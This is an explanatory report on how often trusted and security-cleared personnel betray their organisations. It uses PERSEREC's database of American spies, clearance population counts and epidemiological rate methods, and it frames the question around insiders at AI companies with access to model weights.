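# Base rates of malicious insiders among cleared and trusted personnel

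## What a betrayal rate measures and how it is calculated

A malicious insider is a person who has authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or premises and knowingly misuses it. Examples include a clerk who sells codebooks to a foreign embassy and an engineer who copies a chip design before leaving for a competitor. Governments and some companies vet candidates before granting access, but vetting occasionally fails. The base rate of malicious insiders is how common such betrayal is in a whole group, without considering what is known about any particular member. Security planners need it to judge whether a thousand trusted people are likely to produce a betrayal every few years or once a century.

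Much of the evidence concerns people with US security clearances. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information. Holders also need a job that requires particular secrets, so at any time only some cleared people are "in access", meaning that they may currently see classified material. PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre, keeps a database of known American spies. Calculating a rate from it requires dividing the number of spies by the size of a relevant population, such as everyone with a clearance or everyone in access.

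No comparable record exists for a newer group, the AI company staff who can access model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model). Weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to run a model for about 750 words of text. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. He still needs computing power and the model's architecture, but an engineer can memorise the architecture, and a thief might infer it from the weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which is too much to memorise, so someone has to copy them.

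### Who counts, and for which act

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access, including contractors and repair staff. CISA classifies the harm insiders do by intent. Negligent insiders know the rules but ignore them, for example by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. Others make mistakes, such as mistyping the address on a confidential email. A betrayal rate should exclude both groups, although both can do great damage.

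An outsider who logs in with a stolen password is not an insider, but an employee who knowingly gives a password to a criminal gang is a malicious insider, even if only the gang uses it. According to a comment in Security Magazine, malice, honest mistakes and hijacked accounts are very hard to tell apart when they all involve valid credentials. Any statistic based on suspicious logins therefore risks mixing them.

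Definitions based on intent can also exclude people who knowingly misuse their access. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines a malicious insider by the intent to harm, and CISA adds personal benefit or a personal grievance as the reason. Neither wording fits an official who leaks a document because he thinks the public ought to see it, or a spy who wants money and wishes his employer no ill. Knowing misuse is an easier test to apply because it does not depend on reading motives, but some cases remain unclear. An analyst who takes a secret file home to finish work over the weekend knowingly breaks the rule. CISA's categories would make him negligent, though a prosecutor might disagree.

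The acts differ, as do the people who commit them. Espionage passes secrets to a foreign power, a leak gives them to the press or the public, and a departing employee may take them to a new job. Sabotage destroys or corrupts something the organisation needs, while fraud uses access to get money. These acts also come to light differently. A leak is meant to be public, even if the leaker stays hidden, whereas espionage works best when nobody notices it. The rate for one act is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, and published categories sometimes combine them. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA) groups stolen intellectual property with stolen defence secrets, whereas Gardner and colleagues separate them. The term "insider threat" can be broader still. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA's guide to the subject, revised in September 2026, covers workplace violence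 as well as data loss.

### Incidence, prevalence and the risk over a career

Epidemiologists developed the arithmetic for counting cases of disease, and it applies to spies with little change. In a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, two employees begin spying each year, and the average spy is active for four years before capture.

A person-year is one person exposed to the risk for one year, so a staff of 10,000 accumulates 10,000 person-years in a year. Incidence is the number of new betrayals per person-year. If two of the staff start spying each year, incidence is 2 per 10,000 person-years. Prevalence is the share of the staff who are spying at a given moment. If each spy is active for four years, about eight are active at any time, which is a prevalence of 8 in 10,000. *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects* (Rothman, 2002) gives the general rule that prevalence is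 roughly incidence multiplied by average duration, provided that both are stable and the condition is rare.

Career risk is the chance that a person commits a betrayal at some point during their career. For someone who stays thirty years, multiplying an annual rate of 2 in 10,000 by thirty gives 0.6%, or about 1 in 170. The exact figure is 1 − e^(−0.006), which is 0.598%. Rothman considers the multiplication good enough for results up to about 20%, far above any plausible risk of espionage. Multiplying the annual rate by a group's combined years gives the expected number of betrayals in the group.

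The agency could therefore accurately report a rate of 0.02%, 0.08% or 0.6%. Incidence is the better measure of whether vetting works, because it measures how often people turn. Prevalence is more useful to investigators looking for active spies. One can change without the other. If the agency's investigators improve and cut the average spy's run from four years to two, the number of active spies falls from eight to four while incidence stays the same. Arrests rise during the changeover because the investigators are catching four extra spies from the backlog, and a newspaper reader could easily conclude that espionage is getting worse.

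Person-years also account for turnover. An employee who has access for three years and then leaves contributes three person-years, whatever he does later. Without individual records, analysts can estimate person-years by multiplying the average number of people at risk by the length of the period, according to teaching material from the University of Washington.

Medicine has a recent example of these measures being mixed up. In 2022 the World Health Organization repeated an estimate that people with HIV are 100 times likelier than the general population to die by suicide. Haas, Ruffieux and colleagues (2025), in *Is suicide risk 100-fold higher in people with HIV?*, re-examined the twelve underlying studies, kept the seven they judged usable, and found a ratio of about 4.5, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10. The earlier analysis had divided suicides by participants over several years of follow-up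 and compared the result with a one-year rate. Some of its studies counted accidental overdoses along with suicides, and two covered only patients who had already died. It also compared a mostly male group of patients in rich countries with a world average for both sexes.

A betrayal rate is meaningful only if it specifies the act, the group and the period. Rothman gives the example of a newspaper report that 60-year-old women have a 2% risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. That figure is far too high for the next week and much too low for the rest of their lives, so it can't be interpreted without a period. Similar mistakes are easy to make with insiders. Dividing the number of spies over forty years by the number of people who hold clearances today mismatches the periods, and counting embezzlers along with spies changes the act being measured. A survey that covers only organisations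 with a known breach can't give a rate for all organisations, because it leaves out those without one.

### From known cases to an estimate

Nobody outside the invented agency can see its two new spies a year. An outsider sees the cases that somebody found and made public, and has to work back from them:

**true incidence = known cases ÷ (person-years × detection fraction)**

The detection fraction is the share of all betrayals that are ever found and made public. Without it, the formula gives the known rate, which is incidence calculated from public cases alone. Over ten years, the agency's staff work 100,000 person-years and twenty of them betray it. If half of those cases ever become public, the outsider counts ten and gets a known rate of 1 per 10,000 person-years. Dividing that rate by the detection fraction of one half gives the true rate of 2 per 10,000.

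The count of known cases depends on the threshold for including a case. The CERT collection of insider incidents, on which Gardner and colleagues draw, includes a case only after a conviction or a finding of liability. It therefore omits a thief whose employer quietly dismisses him and a spy whose government avoids a trial to protect its secrets. Because the detection fraction covers publicity as well as discovery, it should account for these missing cases. An analyst who adds them to the count and also divides by a low detection fraction has corrected for them twice. The count also depends on how cases are dated and grouped. A spy who starts in one decade and goes to prison in the next can be counted in either, and a ring of five may be counted as one case or as five.

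Errors in the person-years usually come from counting people who could not have committed the act. The teaching site HealthKnowledge notes that, for diseases, including people who are not at risk makes the rate too low. If only 4,000 of the agency's 10,000 employees can see anything secret, and all its spies are among them, the incidence is 2 in 10,000 among all employees but 5 in 10,000 among those with access. When the denominator includes only people with access, the numerator must exclude any spy who never had it.

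*Measures of Disease Frequency*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, describes a subtler mistake. Researchers who enrol healthy 50-year-olds in a heart study should not count the previous fifty years as disease-free time, because anyone who fell ill earlier could not have enrolled. A company makes much the same mistake when it adds up the past service of its current staff and finds no betrayal, because the people it caught no longer work there.

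The detection fraction is by far the least certain term, because undiscovered spies cannot be counted. Lowering it from one half to one tenth makes the estimated incidence five times as high, with no new evidence about any spy. The fraction is also lower for recent years. Most of the agency's spies who began last year are still uncaught, so recent years appear to have fewer spies than they did, and the count for those years will rise as more are arrested. Errors in the terms multiply, so if the person-years could be wrong by a factor of two and the detection fraction by a factor of four, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of eight.

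### What chance does to a small count

Even if every term in the rate is correct, chance could easily have produced six or fifteen cases in a decade instead of ten. The usual model for this variation is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that happen at a steady rate. If the expected number of events is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k is λ^k e^(−λ) / k!.

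Given a count, the distribution also gives the range of expected numbers that could reasonably have produced it. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* (Akaishi, Ishii and colleagues, 2022) does this for ten relapses of a neurological disease. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number is 4.80 to 18.39. If the expected number were at the lower limit, ten or more relapses would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, ten or fewer would be equally rare.

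The same limits apply to the ten known spies in the agency's 100,000 person-years, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what is being counted. The known rate is 1 per 10,000 person-years, with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.8. The interval extends further above the rate than below it, as it usually does with small counts. More cases would narrow it. Fifty spies in 500,000 person-years would give the same rate with an interval from 0.7 to 1.3.

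This interval accounts only for chance variation. If half of all cases are detected, dividing its ends by one half gives about 1.0 and 3.7 in 10,000, but that detection fraction is a guess. The interval also assumes that cases are independent, which is false when a spy recruits a colleague. The Poisson interval is too narrow when cases cluster in this way. Akaishi and colleagues recommend the negative binomial distribution when counts vary more than the Poisson allows.

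A group with no recorded betrayals can still have a betrayal rate above zero. The chance of seeing no events when λ are expected is e^(−λ), which drops to 5% when λ is about 3. So if no events occur in M person-years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/M, a result known as the "rule of three."

Suppose a company has 1,000 trusted employees and goes three years without a known betrayal. That is 3,000 person-years, so the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 a year, five times the true rate in the invented agency. The company would need fifteen such years at the same size to bring the limit down to the agency's rate of 2 in 10,000. These limits assume that the company would have noticed every betrayal. If it would have noticed only half, the upper limit after three years is 2 in 1,000.

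## Known American spies and the rate they imply among cleared people

PERSEREC's database is the fullest public count of American spies, and official tallies of security clearances show roughly how many people held them. Together they imply about 1.3 known cleared spies per million person-years in the 1980s and about 0.4 per million from 1990 to 2015. At the later rate, an organisation with 1,000 cleared staff would have one publicly known spy every 2,500 years on average. The count of known spies is fairly reliable, but the number of cleared people is much less certain because the US government did not fully count them until 2010.

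### Who counts as a spy

The Defense Department set up PERSEREC in 1986, the year after the authorities arrested eleven Americans for espionage, including John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union. The commission that looked into the arrests had found little research to guide it, so PERSEREC's staff began to build a database from newspapers, biographies and published case histories. Wood and Wiskoff (1992) reviewed more than 150 possible spies for the first report on the database, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, and kept 117. They excluded people if there was no clear evidence that they had committed espionage or intended to, such as those caught with classified documents who showed no sign of wanting to pass them on.

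*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) raised the count to 150 and moved the starting date from 1945 to 1947 to leave out wartime cases. The count was 173 in 2008 and 209 in the most recent edition, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig, 2017). Some of the 36 people added after 2008 were spies from earlier years who had only recently been exposed. For example, Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, but her indictment became public only in 2013.

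Wood and Wiskoff had three criteria for including a case. Herbig has five, which admit:

- people whom a court convicted of espionage, of attempting it or of conspiring to commit it, and people who admitted that they intended to;
- people who killed themselves after prosecutors had charged them with espionage but before the trial or sentencing was over;
- people who escaped prosecution despite clear evidence, because they defected, died early in the investigation, received immunity or were allowed to retire;
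- people who faced clear evidence and an espionage-related charge but struck a plea bargain for something else, such as mishandling classified documents;
- people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign power, if there is evidence that they collected information and passed it on, tried to or meant to.

This threshold is lower than the CERT collection's, and it also includes people who failed. Of the 209 people, 54 never delivered anything, usually because the FBI or a military investigator caught them first. Glenn Shriver took $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers to apply for jobs at the State Department and the CIA, and went to prison without ever seeing a classified document. The database therefore counts everyone who set out to betray secrets, including those who didn't succeed.

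PERSEREC's database includes only US citizens, but this hardly affects a rate among cleared people, since only citizens are eligible for clearances. Its reliance on published sources matters more. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that government files contain further cases that remain classified, so the database omits some of the spies the government has identified.

### Three cohorts

Herbig sorts the 209 people by the date they began to spy, which is the date needed to calculate incidence. The "main motive" in the table is a person's only motive or, if there were several, the one PERSEREC's coders judged strongest.

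| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Top Secret clearance | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Secret or Confidential clearance | 13 | 19 | 11 |
| No clearance | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Clearance unknown | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Volunteers | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Recruits | 33 | 27 | 27 |
| Intercepted before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Main motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
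| Main motive: divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |

In every period, spies who offered themselves to a recipient (volunteers) have outnumbered those whom somebody else approached first (recruits). Of the 27 recruits who have begun spying since 1990, 11 were brought in by a friend or relative rather than a foreign intelligence officer.

The 1980s cohort is the largest, with 74 spies, even though it covers only 10 years, compared with 33 years for the cohort before it and 26 years for the one after. More than half of its members were under 30, nearly half were in the military, and money was the main motive for almost two thirds. Herbig and Wiskoff suggest calling the period the "decade of the unsuccessful spy". Many telephoned or walked into an embassy, although the FBI was known to watch the embassies that spies were likely to approach, and 29 of the 74 got no further than the attempt.

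Some of the surge came from more cases becoming public. Wood and Wiskoff note that the Carter administration decided in 1977 to prosecute espionage aggressively. New laws on surveillance and on handling secrets in court soon made trials easier. Herbig and Wiskoff partly attribute a threefold increase in public cases in the 1980s to these changes. Earlier, the government had more often dealt with spies quietly, so the count for 1947–1979 probably misses more spies than the later counts do. The changes can't explain the fall after 1990, though, because prosecutors kept using the new laws.

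People who began spying after 1990 were older than earlier spies. Half were at least 40, and three quarters were civilians. Almost as many were motivated mainly by loyalty to another country or cause as by money. In the 1980s, two thirds of attempts and deliveries were aimed at the Soviet Union and its allies. After 1990 only 13% were, and China was the most common recipient. The figures on motive deserve some caution because the coders worked from press reports and court papers, and spies tend to describe their motives favorably after an arrest.

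### Spies without a clearance

Of the 209, 62 held no clearance when they began spying. Twenty-one of those 62 had an accomplice with access to the secrets. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, worked in a Washington bank and transcribed what her husband had memorised or noted down at the State Department, and the couple passed it to Cuba. Others stole classified material, including Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a firm that transcribed testimony for Congress and federal agencies, who took home classified pages he was supposed to tear up.

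People without clearances made up 18% of the first cohort, 28% of the second and 43% of the third. Herbig's list of names and methods suggests that this share rose because prosecutors started to charge acts that earlier spies could have committed without entering the database, not because spying moved outside the cleared workforce. Of the 21 uncleared spies who began in the 1980s, only one passed unclassified information. Of the 29 who began since 1990, 16 passed material that was either unclassified or subject only to export restrictions, and six of those 16 worked for Cuba.

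A rate among cleared people has to exclude all 62, which leaves 51, 50 and 37 spies known to have held a clearance in the three cohorts. The nine people whose clearance status PERSEREC could not establish would add little to these counts, even if all were cleared.

Twelve of the 62 began spying only after their access had ended. Ten drew on memory and two had put documents aside. Robert Hoffman, a Navy submarine specialist, retired in 2011 and a year later wrote out secrets from memory for FBI agents posing as Russians. There is a case for counting such people, since everything they betrayed had come to them through a clearance, but the rates below exclude them because they had stopped accumulating cleared person-years before they began. Including them would raise the count from 50 to 55 for the 1980s and from 37 to 43 for 1990–2015, so the rates are slightly low for anyone also concerned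 about former staff.

### Leaks, exports and trade secrets

Herbig defines "classic" espionage as passing controlled national security information, usually to a foreign government. It accounts for about 95% of the first two cohorts and 78% of the third, including seven people in the third who leaked to the press, activists or lobbyists. Most of the rest were convicted only of acting as foreign agents (eleven people) or breaking export controls (four). Herbig devotes a long chapter to economic espionage, the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government's benefit, but only one of the 209 people is coded under it, and he began before 1980. The database is therefore nearly useless for estimating how often employees steal company secrets.

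The seven leakers are 10% of the people who began since 1990 and 3% of the whole database. Herbig leaves out Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave National Security Agency (NSA) documents to journalists in 2013, because he has not stood trial. This seems inconsistent with the rule that admits people who defected before prosecution. Samuel Morison, a Navy analyst who sent satellite photographs to a British magazine in 1984, is coded as a classic spy whose recipient was the United Kingdom, rather than as a leaker.

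These numbers mostly reflect how willing prosecutors were to bring charges. According to Herbig, the Obama administration prosecuted roughly a dozen leakers, more than all its predecessors since 1945. Leaks were common long before that. GAO's *Information Security* (1989), a survey by Congress's audit office, records 144 known unauthorised disclosures of classified information in 1986 and 177 in 1987. About 3.2 million people held clearances, so agencies noticed around 50 disclosures per million cleared people each year, nearly forty times the known rate of espionage in the same decade.

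The comparison is rough, because GAO counted incidents and one official can cause several. Some disclosures also come from officials testing reactions to a policy with their superiors' tacit approval. But incidents far outnumber prosecutions. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department, which opened 26 investigations, identified 14 suspects and indicted nobody. The seven leakers in a database of convicted and near-convicted spies therefore can't be used to estimate how often cleared people leak.

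### How many people hold clearances

The denominator comes from several official counts that measure slightly different things. GAO's *The Government's Program for Protecting National Security Information* (1985) gives about 4.3 million cleared government and contractor employees in March 1985, excluding the NSA and the CIA. GAO's later survey gives 3.7 million for the end of 1985 and 3.2 million for the end of 1987, a fall that GAO attributes mainly to a Pentagon programme to cut unnecessary clearances. The earlier drop of 600,000 between March and the end of 1985 is large for nine months, and a difference in counting may explain part of it.

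None of these figures is exact. For the survey, GAO sent questionnaires to 51 agencies and received 48 replies. It did not ask the CIA, it accepted estimates where agencies had no records, and it did not verify the answers. Omitting intelligence staff probably affected the figures less than relying on the agencies' estimates, since there were perhaps one or two hundred thousand such staff.

Only scattered estimates exist for the following two decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* cites GAO figures of 3.2 million for 1993 and 2.4 million for 2009. Congress then ordered annual counts, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, found far more people than anyone had estimated. By October 2012 the total was 4.92 million. GAO's 2009 estimate omitted some intelligence employees,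 but including them would have raised it to only a little more than half the official total.

Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in who counts as "cleared". ODNI counts everyone found eligible for access. Its *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* separates people who have access from people who are eligible but would get access only if they needed it. Many in the second group are in the military and might need access at short notice. Others have left cleared jobs but have clearances that haven't expired, as Kyzer explains on the news site ClearanceJobs. An agency asked how many clearances it has could reasonably count everyone who is eligible or only those who have access.

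The cleared population peaked at 5.15 million in October 2013, of whom 60% had access to classified information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million*. Two years later it was 4.25 million. ODNI attributed the 2015 decrease mostly to the Defense Department's "data quality initiatives", according to the Federation's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. Much of the fall therefore came from cleaning up records, and the 2013 peak presumably included people who should already have been removed.

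The number of people in access changed much less. It was about 3.1 million in 2013, 2.84 million in 2016, 2.83 million in 2017 and 2.9 million in 2019, when 4.2 million people were eligible. The number in access is the better denominator for an espionage rate, but it is available only for recent years.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's fact sheet *Personnel Vetting (PV)* reports about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under continuous vetting in fiscal 2025. This figure gives a sense of current scale but does not extend the series, because it counts people the agency monitors, and that number may differ from the number who hold clearances.

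### The rate for all cleared people

The three counts from the 1980s run from 3.2 to 4.3 million. Taking 3.8 million as an average gives 38 million person-years over the decade, and the known rate is:

**50 spies ÷ 38 million person-years = 1.3 per million person-years**

With 50 cases, the 95% Poisson interval for the expected number is 37 to 66, so the interval for the rate is about 1.0 to 1.7 per million. The choice of denominator matters nearly as much. The rate would be 1.2 per million if the population had been 4.3 million throughout, and 1.6 per million if it had been 3.2 million.

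The period from 1990 to 2015 needs more assumptions. Suppose that the cleared population stayed at 3.2 million until 1993, rose steadily to ODNI's 4.86 million in 2011, and then followed the official counts. The total over 26 years is about 105 million person-years:

**37 spies ÷ 105 million person-years = 0.35 per million person-years**

The interval is 0.25 to 0.49 per million. The rate would be 0.44 if the cleared population had stayed at 3.2 million, and 0.28 if it had stayed at its 2013 peak. If 60% to 70% of cleared people had access to classified information throughout, as in the years with data, the rate among them was 0.5 to 0.6 per million. This is still well below the 1980s figure, which would be higher if GAO's counts included people without access.

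The 1990–2015 cohort is also less complete than its dates suggest. The last person in it began spying in September 2013, so 2014 and 2015 add almost nine million person-years but no spies. Splitting the cohort by Herbig's start dates shows the effect. One spy's clearance status is unknown, and the split counts him as cleared.

| Began | Known spies, cleared or possibly cleared | Million person-years | Rate per million |
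|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 14 | 34 | 0.4 |
| 2000–2009 | 20 | 43 | 0.5 |
| 2010–2015 | 4 | 28 | 0.1 |

The rate was about the same in the 1990s and the 2000s, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. The apparent sharp drop after 2010 is what one would expect if the database closed before investigators had caught many of the most recent spies. A rate of 0.4 or slightly more therefore describes the period after the Cold War better than 0.35.

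The fall from the 1980s is too large to be chance. The 1980s rate was 3.7 times the rate for 1990–2015, with a 95% interval from about 2.4 to 5.7. Late discoveries will narrow the gap, but the rates for the 1990s and 2000s are still only about a third of the 1980s rate. Adjusting for changes in what counts as espionage widens the gap. All the leakers except John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, still had clearances or may have had them. Up to six of the 37 cleared spies were therefore leakers who would probably not have faced charges in the 1980s. Excluding all six lowers the later rate to about 0.3.

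A simpler explanation is that the 1980s were unusual. No official count of cleared people covers the earlier decades, but if there were about four million throughout 1947–1979, the 51 known cleared spies of that cohort would give a rate near 0.4 per million per year. The four million is an assumption, and some cases must have stayed hidden because the government used to avoid public trials. Still, the estimate suggests that planners should treat 1.3 per million as the figure for a bad decade, when the Soviet Union was a rich and well-known buyer of secrets and thousands of young servicemen knew where to find its embassy.

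The Poisson intervals are somewhat too narrow because spies recruit each other. Wood and Wiskoff found that 43% of the first 117 spies acted with partners or in groups. At least five people who began in the 1980s joined one of two rings, run by John Walker and by the Army sergeant Clyde Conrad. If the decade's 50 cleared spies made only 35 independent decisions, the interval would widen from 1.0–1.7 to about 0.9–1.8. Uncertainty about the population is at least as large, and uncertainty about spies who were never found is much larger than either.

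Herbig and Wiskoff found that the number of known American spies active at one time peaked in 1985, when 35 people were spying or trying to. About four million people held clearances, so that is roughly 9 per million. Some of the 35 had no clearance, which makes the rate among cleared people slightly lower, but later investigations have added names, which raises it slightly.

The risk is still small over a whole career. At 0.4 per million a year, someone who holds a clearance for thirty years has about a 1 in 83,000 chance of becoming a publicly known spy. At the 1980s rate, the chance is about 1 in 25,000.

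### Top Secret and Secret holders

The average rate for all cleared people hides a large difference between clearance levels. A Top Secret clearance covers information whose loss would do the gravest damage. GAO found that about 664,000 people held one at the end of 1986 and 671,000 a year later, or 21% of all cleared people. Yet Top Secret holders account for 31 of the 50 cleared spies of the 1980s.

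By 2015 there were 1.36 million Top Secret holders, 32% of the total. No breakdown exists for most years in between, so the estimates below assume that the share was 21% throughout the 1980s and averaged 27% from 1990 to 2015.

| Period and clearance | Known spies | Million person-years | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989, Top Secret | 31 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.7–5.6 |
| 1980–1989, Secret or Confidential | 19 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.4–1.0 |
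| 1990–2015, Top Secret | 26 | 28 | 0.9 | 0.6–1.4 |
| 1990–2015, Secret or Confidential | 11 | 77 | 0.14 | 0.07–0.26 |

In both periods, the known rate among Top Secret holders was more than six times the rate among other cleared people. The assumed shares don't explain this difference. After 1990, the rate among Top Secret holders would be 1.2 per million if they were 21% of cleared people and 0.8 per million if they were 32%.

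Some of the difference comes from people who hold clearances they don't use. In 2017, 91% of Top Secret holders had access to classified information, compared with 60% of Secret and Confidential holders. If those shares held for the whole period after 1990, the rates among people with access were about 1.0 and 0.24 per million, and the ratio drops from more than six to about four.

The gradient appears to continue above Top Secret. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence material that requires special permission on top of a clearance. GAO counted between 170,000 and 185,000 people with that permission in 1986 and 1987. Eleven of them, in effect, began to spy during the 1980s, which implies a rate of about 6 per million person-years. The interval is wide, from 3 to 11 per million, because there are so few cases. The estimate is also too high by some margin, because the spies include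 CIA staff and GAO's count does not.

People with better secrets have more to sell, and foreign services put more effort into approaching them, either of which could explain this pattern. Counterintelligence officers also watch them more closely, which would raise the known rate even if they spied no more often than others. PERSEREC's counts can't separate these explanations. Still, for a small, carefully chosen group close to something valuable, the Top Secret rate is a better starting point than the average for everyone with a clearance. At that rate, a group of a thousand such people would produce one known spy about every thousand years, or about every 250 years at the 1980s rate.

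### Since 2015

PERSEREC has since changed what it collects. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied people who deliberately removed Defense Department material without permission, classified or not, and whether or not they tried to pass it on. It found 83 people arrested after 19 November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017, or about 2.6 a year.

That happens to equal the yearly average in Herbig's last cohort, but the two groups only partly overlap. Jaros and colleagues include hoarders, whom Wood and Wiskoff had excluded, and leave out anyone who took secrets belonging only to other agencies, such as the CIA. They also select cases by date of arrest, so some of the 83 had begun to spy well before 1985. Their study confirms that such cases continued at a rate of a few a year, but it can't show whether cleared people who started after 2015 betrayed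 secrets more or less often than their predecessors.

Cases have continued since 2015. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, offered submarine secrets to a foreign government in 2020, and Jack Teixeira of the Air National Guard posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Without a systematic count, however, the rate of known cases among people who began after 2015 is unknown.

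With about 4.1 million people eligible for access to classified information, the ten years from 2016 to 2025 contain 41 million person-years. At a rate of 0.4 per million person-years, about 16 cleared people who began spying or leaking in those years would eventually become publicly known, though chance alone could make the number anything from 9 to 25. At the rate of the 1980s, it would be about 54. A count made today would fall short of the eventual total, so a low count would be weak evidence of a low rate. A count well above 25 would be strong evidence that the rate had risen.

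## How many spies are never found

Estimating the true rate of spying from the known rate requires the detection fraction, the share of spies who are caught, which nobody can observe directly. The careers of known spies offer some evidence. Better evidence comes from two occasions when Western governments obtained an adversary's records and investigators could compare them with the spies they had caught. For cleared Americans, a detection fraction between one fifth and one half fits this evidence best, though one twentieth is possible for spies whose foreign employer has no American source inside it.

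### How long spying lasts

Of the Americans who began spying between 1947 and 1979, 37% spied for five years or more, according to Herbig. The share fell to 26% for those who began in the 1980s and 18% for those who began between 1990 and 2015. Herbig sees this as good news for counterespionage, but part of the fall is probably an artefact of when the data end. The database closed in 2015, so someone who began spying in 2012 could enter it only if his career was short. Spies who were still active in 2015 are missing, which makes the newest cohort look smaller and its careers shorter than they really are.

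The first cohort gives a rough idea of how many later spies have yet to be found, because investigators have had decades to find its members. About 30% of them spied for less than a year or never delivered anything, a third lasted between one and five years, and the rest lasted longer. If cleared people who began spying between 2010 and 2015 had similar careers, and every career ended in exposure, a little under half of them would have been exposed by the end of 2015. The four known cases from those years would then imply about nine in total, and the rate would rise from 0.1 to about 0.3 per million person-years. With so few cases the estimate is very uncertain, but delays in detection could easily explain all of the apparent sharp drop in espionage after 2010.

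The military share of each cohort also affects career length. Fischer, in *Espionage by the Numbers*, analysed 148 Americans arrested for espionage between 1945 and 1998. Investigators stopped 37% of the military offenders at their first attempt, but 17% of the civilians. Three quarters of the people who began after 1990 were civilians, so this alone should make their careers longer than those of the 1980s cohort.

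Spies can also be exposed long after they stop spying. According to *Be Aware*, a Military.com article on how spies are caught, the FBI arrested former NSA employee Robert Lipka in 1996, 30 years after he left the agency and 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence.

Victor Manuel Rocha went undiscovered for even longer. He joined the State Department in 1981, worked for a time on the National Security Council staff and was ambassador to Bolivia when he retired in 2002. The FBI arrested him in December 2023, and prosecutors said he had worked for Cuba since at least 1981. He pleaded guilty the next year and received a 15-year sentence. Much of the evidence came from Rocha himself, who boasted of his four decades of service to Cuba when he met an undercover FBI agent posing as a Cuban contact. Félix Rodríguez, a former CIA officer, has said that a Cuban defector told him in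 2006 that Rocha was a spy, but that he did not believe it.

Rocha is not among Herbig's 209 people. Adding him to the cleared spies who began in the 1980s would raise their number from 50 to 51 and the decade's rate by 2%. If Cuba recruited him before he had a clearance, he would not belong in that count. A late discovery like this has a much larger effect on prevalence, the number of spies active at a given time, because Rocha spied inside the government for about 21 years. Someone the FBI catches on his first visit to an embassy adds almost nothing to that number. Estimates of how many spies are active today are therefore more sensitive to missing cases than estimates of how many people turn each year.

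### How investigators catch them

*Be Aware* lists four ways in which spies come to light: U.S. sources inside the foreign intelligence service, routine counterintelligence monitoring, tips from friends or spouses, and the spies' own mistakes. Sources inside the foreign intelligence service exposed about half of the cleared Americans who have been arrested for spying. Some of these sources were defectors, and others still worked there while secretly helping the United States.

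Even a careful spy has no defence against a source from the foreign intelligence service he works for, while a careless one may survive for years if no such source exists. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, first sold secrets to Moscow in 1979. The FBI identified him only in late 2000, after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for material from his file, and arrested him the following February. If nobody had been willing to sell that material, Hanssen might have retired undetected. He and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had also given the Soviets the names of officers who were secretly working for the United States, and Moscow executed several of them. Any of those officers might have exposed other American spies, so one successful spy can reduce the fraction of other spies who are caught.

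Fischer's figures describe only spies who were caught. Of these, 26% were caught on their first attempt and about another 20% within a year. The percentages would be the same if another thousand spies had escaped, so they don't show how likely a spy is to be caught. *Be Aware* cites similar figures and concludes that a would-be spy who doesn't understand counterintelligence is likely to be caught, but its figures have the same limitation and don't support that conclusion.

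Some spies are easier to catch than others. In Fischer's data, almost 40% of the volunteers were caught in the act, compared with 7% of the recruits. Volunteers have to make the first contact themselves, often with an embassy that the FBI is watching, while recruits usually deal from the start with someone who knows how to avoid attention.

Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat* found that about 75% of cleared Americans arrested over a twenty-year period had volunteered or had joined a friend who volunteered, and concluded that most insider espionage begins on the insider's initiative. That conclusion could be wrong if investigators catch these spies more often than those recruited by a foreign service. Suppose investigators eventually find 60% of the spies who start on their own initiative and 20% of those whom a foreign service approaches. Then 75 known cases of the first kind and 25 of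 the second would imply 125 of each, so foreign recruitment would be as common as volunteering but account for only a quarter of arrests.

### The Soviet cables

During the Second World War, the US Army collected copies of coded Soviet telegrams to and from the United States. The Soviets had enciphered them with one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if each sheet is used only once, but they had used some sheets twice. Army code-breakers started work in 1943, read their first espionage messages in 1946 and continued, later as part of the NSA, until 1980. The project, known as Venona, stayed secret until 1995.

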